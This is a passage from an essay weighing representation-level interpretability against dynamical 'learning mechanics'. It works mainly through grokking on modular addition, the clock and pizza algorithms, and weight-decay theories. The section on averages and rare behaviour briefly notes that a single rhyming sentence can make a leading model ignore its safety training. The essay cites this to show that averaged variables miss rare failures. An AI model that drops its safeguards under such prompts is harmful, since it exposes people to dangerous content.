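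There is also good evidence that different networks share regularities. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. The internal states of language models and vision models also become more alike as the models improve, although how alike depends on the measure used. But these internal similarities are between representations, so while a theory of dynamics could try to explain them, they are no reason to stop talking about representations.

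### Saphra's argument from history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that most researchers focus too much on the finished model. In the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra recalls that Europeans long thought a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was graciously honouring a guest. It is hard to recognise that the bird is being tricked without considering how cuckoos evolved. In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapts a famous remark about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the ordinary form of gradient descent, which uses random batches.

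Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to only one category, such as cats. When researchers stopped such neurons from forming during training, the network performed better, so a neuron's selectivity doesn't show that the network needs it. Saphra suggests that these neurons may be vestigial, like an organ an animal has inherited but no longer uses.

Experiments on a trained model can also mislead. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may interact with so many other parts that French suffers along with much else. Training history can help distinguish these cases, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. In one language model, a structure formed just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar. Saphra also recommends comparing many training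 runs that start from different random weights. If a structure and a behaviour occur together across all of them, they are probably linked.

This is a strong argument for studying training, but it supports only the weak conclusion. Knowing how a structure developed doesn't establish what it does now. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight, but that doesn't explain how a wing works. Saphra's examples also depend on some description of what the structures do, since they concern cats, French and grammar.

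### Learning mechanics and the two lenses

Simon and colleagues, who proposed the name "learning mechanics" in April 2026, also defend the weak conclusion. They want a theory that starts from the rules of training, makes numerical predictions and comes with a clear account of where it fails. Their evidence that such a theory is emerging includes solvable models such as deep linear networks, limits in which networks become infinitely wide or deep, and simple laws such as scaling laws and the edge of stability. They call it a mechanics because gradients move a network's weights much as forces move objects.

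They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. At a third level, which they call psychology, researchers study a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect all three to be necessary and describe how the first two could help each other. Researchers who look for features usually assume that features are directions in activation space, that each is located in an identifiable part of the network, that few are active at once, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability researchers find things for the theory to explain, such as induction heads.

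They also concede that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Their example is that nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it.

The 2025 essay *Interpretability through two lenses* uses the same comparison but is more optimistic about physics. It argues that the search for features makes models more complicated, because researchers attach extra networks to them and then have to interpret millions of features. A physicist would look for a few principles that hold for all models, ideally something like the second law of thermodynamics. The essay still calls the two approaches complementary. It expects physics to help explain, among other things, how training a model to predict the next word can lead it to plan hundreds of words ahead. Experimenters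 have already answered a small part of that question by looking for representations and replacing a planned rhyme inside a model.

### A network that learned to add

The two kinds of explanation are easiest to compare on a task simple enough for both, such as modular addition (addition with remainders), which a small transformer performed by rotating numbers around circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. It memorised these within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, but still failed on new sums. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

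Nanda and colleagues also identified which part of the network performs each step. The embedding turns each number into a cosine and a sine for each circle, attention and the MLP add the rotations, and the output weights apply the scoring formula to every candidate answer. The five frequencies, or speeds of rotation, were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the correct answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 5. The neighbouring answer 14 scores −2.0, and 30 scores 1.2.

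The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP that carry these cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

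They then used the algorithm to study training. At each point, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the network's scores and the training loss with those five removed.

| Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | The network memorises the training sums |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | The circuit forms, but new sums still go wrong |
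| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorised solution disappears and new sums come out right |

The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process. Both measurements are macroscopic variables, but nobody could have defined them without first finding the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the improvement would come.

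### Why the network generalises late

Several dynamical theories explain the delay by weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates this with a model that has only two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Training minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The weights start at −1 and 1. The first term pushes both of them up equally, so they soon get close to 0 and 2, which fits the example. But the model now thinks that 3 + 5 is 10.

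From then on, only weight decay matters much. Under gradient flow, the difference between the weights is

w₂ − w₁ = 2e^(−2λt)

and the model's answer to 3 + 5 is about 8 plus this difference. As the difference shrinks, both weights approach 1 and the model adds correctly. With λ = 0.01, the difference falls to 0.1 at time 150. With λ = 0.001, this takes until time 1,500.

Musat proves a general version for very small learning rates and weight decay. Once a network has memorised its data, it moves through the set of weights with zero loss, in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, reach a similar result for many kinds of loss. They find that the slow phase begins at a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

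Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives how long the delay should be. When weight decay is weak, the number of updates is proportional to

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

where η is the learning rate and β is the momentum, the share of each update that carries over into the next. With β = 0.9, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, this quantity is 10,000, and halving the weight decay doubles it. Kim's theory is exact only for linear models, but the measured delay in modular addition followed the same formula.

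Dynamics can also help explain the circles. Musat derived an equation for the first layer of a two-layer network by assuming that the second layer always adjusts to fit the training data. The first layer then minimises the sum of its own squared weights and those of the second layer, where the second layer has the smallest squared weights that still fit the training data exactly. This quantity contains no circles or frequencies. Musat simulated the equation for addition modulo 37, with the training loss at exactly zero throughout. For the first 500 steps, the network did no better than chance on new sums. After about 2,000 steps, it got them all right, and its embeddings had formed circles.

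Other theories reach similar results in different ways. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) correctly predicts that neurons will group by frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) explains how the wave-like structure forms without assuming the known circuit, and finds that weight decay has to exceed a threshold.

| Question | The algorithm | The dynamical theories |
|---|---|---|
| What will the trained network answer to 55 + 71? | 13, with a predicted score for every other answer | We would have to follow every weight |
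| What happens if we delete frequency 42? | The loss rises sharply | No prediction until someone finds the frequency |
| What happens to the delay if we halve the weight decay? | No prediction | It doubles |
| Why does the network use circles? | No answer | They let it fit the data with small weights |

Musat's simulation is about the best possible evidence that dynamics can replace representation-level explanation. An equation containing only weights and data produced both the delay and the circles, and it also meets some philosophers' requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of a mechanism. But Musat found the circles by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and knew to look for them because earlier researchers had reverse-engineered similar networks. Deriving a representation also does not eliminate it, just as Newton's derivation of Kepler's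 laws did not change the fact that planets move in ellipses.

Knowing a network's representations can also help explain and change its learning dynamics. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the known circular representations. It argues that an ordinary network must learn both to ignore the lengths of its vectors and to align their angles, and it speeds up learning with an architecture suited to the circle. Without knowledge of the representation, there would have been no reason to try this architecture.

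The dynamical theories also conflict with each other. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists five kinds of explanation for grokking, including the formation of representations, changes in weight size, and competition between circuits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops the last of these for modular addition, where circuits that memorise compete with circuits that generalise, so its account is hard to classify as purely dynamical. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other constraint, but in the model studied in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay before generalisation can persist without weight decay. Different dynamics can therefore produce the same delay, just as different circuits can produce the same answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses both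 dynamical and representation-level explanation, following two-layer networks from their training dynamics to the finished algorithm.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also reach the same answers with different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two such algorithms. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described, places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice it falls in.

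For example, on a 12-hour clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The midpoints of both pairs lie on the line through 12½ and 6½, so a network can read the answer from the line. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the face, and the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

For a single circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores, where p is the number that we divide by:

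clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

A pizza network gets round this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. They also found three further circles in its embeddings that contributed little to its answers. They suspect that these formed early in training to compensate for the weaknesses of the main three, and that weight decay later made them almost irrelevant. If so, the extra circles are an example of the vestigial structures Saphra warns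 about.

Accuracy cannot distinguish the two algorithms, because both can reach 100%, but Zhong and colleagues found two macroscopic variables that can. One measures whether the scores respond in the same way to changes in either number, and was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network. The other measures how little the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, and was 0.17 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock. The researchers also drew something like a physicist's phase diagram, in which networks switched from the pizza to the clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

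A single number can therefore distinguish two algorithms, but Zhong and colleagues needed to know the algorithms to choose the right numbers. More general measures are less reliable. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock's formula explains 81% of the variance in scores generated by the pizza's formula, and vice versa, so a researcher who tested only one formula could easily accept the wrong one. The overlap comes from an extra factor in the pizza's formula. The factor averages 2/π and its square averages ½, and (2/π)²/½ is about 0.81.

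Later work disputes whether there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks do the same thing at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied Zhong and colleagues' original two networks, treating all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a flat disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave much the same result. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks.

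No loss curve or measurement of sharpness could settle this dispute, because it is about representations. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely heavily on statistics, such as how often a neuron responds most strongly when the two numbers are equal. Macroscopic variables can summarise how a network represents something, so they are not sharply distinct from representations.

### Averages and rare behaviour

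One reader of *Interpretability through two lenses* objected that physics-style variables are too coarse to make AI safe. A single rhyming sentence can sometimes get a leading model to ignore its safety training, and a variable that averages over millions of weights won't reveal that weakness. If a fault adds 10 to the loss on one token in ten million, the average loss rises by only 0.000001. Nobody would notice that increase, even if the token belonged to instructions for making a weapon.

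The reader also proposed that a variable is valuable only if we can control it easily and predictably. Learning rate and weight decay meet this condition during training, but neither lets us prevent a specific reply.

The essay's author replied that the comparison with physics was mostly an analogy, and that features and circuits are useful too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that the problem comes from averaging over everything, and dynamical explanations don't have to do that. Cohen and colleagues' equation for the average path tracks every weight, and Wang and colleagues measured how attention heads affect individual tokens. We could also average over dangerous requests alone, but someone would have to decide which requests are dangerous, and that requires understanding what they mean. A search for features can miss rare behaviour too, since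 researchers examine only some of a model's features on some of its inputs.

### Can mechanics reach meaning?

Simon and colleagues hope researchers will eventually define features mathematically, which they list as an open problem. They also want a theory of the structure in data, because a network's internal states may largely reflect what it was trained on. Both would bring learning mechanics closer to addressing questions about meaning.

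But neither would make representations unnecessary. In modular addition, the inputs are numbers, so we can describe what the network represents in the same mathematical language as its weights. For Texas, we would need to show how an internal state relates to texts about Texas and how the network uses that relation. We could write this as equations, but the equations would describe a representation. Information about z, in Yetman's sense, is also a mathematical quantity, and we cannot calculate it without choosing a z.

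Dynamical equations have the advantage of not presupposing human concepts. Anyone who labels features risks finding only the concepts they expected, and the "spacing fin" that Wang and colleagues discovered shows that a less guided method can find something new. But much of what we want to explain already involves human concepts. If someone asks why a model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", they could recalculate the answer from a list of activations without learning that the model was treating Dallas as a city in California.

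### How far the theory is from large models

We can explain only tiny or heavily simplified networks by solving equations. Musat's equation for the first layer applies to two-layer networks and does not cover the type of loss that language models use. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts of the process are already useful.

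Their best example concerns the learning rate. With the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Engineers can now find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. This works for networks much narrower than the theory strictly covers, and nobody fully understands why.

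That is a success with large models, but engineers can only use it to decide how to train a model, not to predict what the model will do. Interpretability researchers face a similar gap. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small transformer, and their measurements apply only to that task. Still, researchers who look for representations can explain some individual answers of large models, such as "Austin". Nobody has yet done this with equations of training alone.

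### A network that learned about a gas

*Is the end of Insight in sight?* (Tucny, Durve and Succi, 2025) tests whether a network that has learned some physics shows it in its weights. The network predicts how a thin gas flows around a grid of cylinders. It takes a position and a measure of how thin the gas is, and gives the gas's velocity, pressure and internal stresses. It learned from simulations based on the Boltzmann equation, which describes how molecules move and collide. Training also penalised it for breaking the equations that govern the flow's mass and momentum, and networks trained this way are called physics-informed.

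Succi and a colleague had earlier suggested reading the layers of a network as steps in time, with the weights acting like a physical equation. In many such equations, each point in space affects only its neighbours, so the corresponding table of weights has large numbers along its main diagonal and the two diagonals beside it, and almost nothing elsewhere. Tucny and colleagues found no such pattern. In the first and the last of the layers they examined, the weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, as if drawn at random. They conclude that a network can reach the same results as a physical simulation in a quite different way.

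The bell curves do count against the pattern Tucny and colleagues were looking for. In a table of 100 by 100 weights, only 298 lie on those three diagonals, so almost all the others should have been close to zero. But a bell curve shows only how common each value is, not where it is in the table. The entries of a random rotation in 100 dimensions also follow a bell curve, as do those of the rotation that reverses it, yet applying one after the other gives back exactly what we started with. Tucny and colleagues argue that multiplying such tables together gives something just as random, but this need not be true of layers that were trained together. The addition network's circles were similarly hard to see until researchers applied a Fourier transform.

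The result counts against the idea that a network's dynamics copy the dynamics of what it has learned about. It is much weaker evidence that the network contains no representation of the gas, because the researchers examined only the weights and did not probe or change activations. They also acknowledge that this is a single example. A better test would look for a quantity that the network needs but is not given as input, such as the distance to the nearest cylinder, and check whether changing it inside the network changes the predicted flow in the right way.
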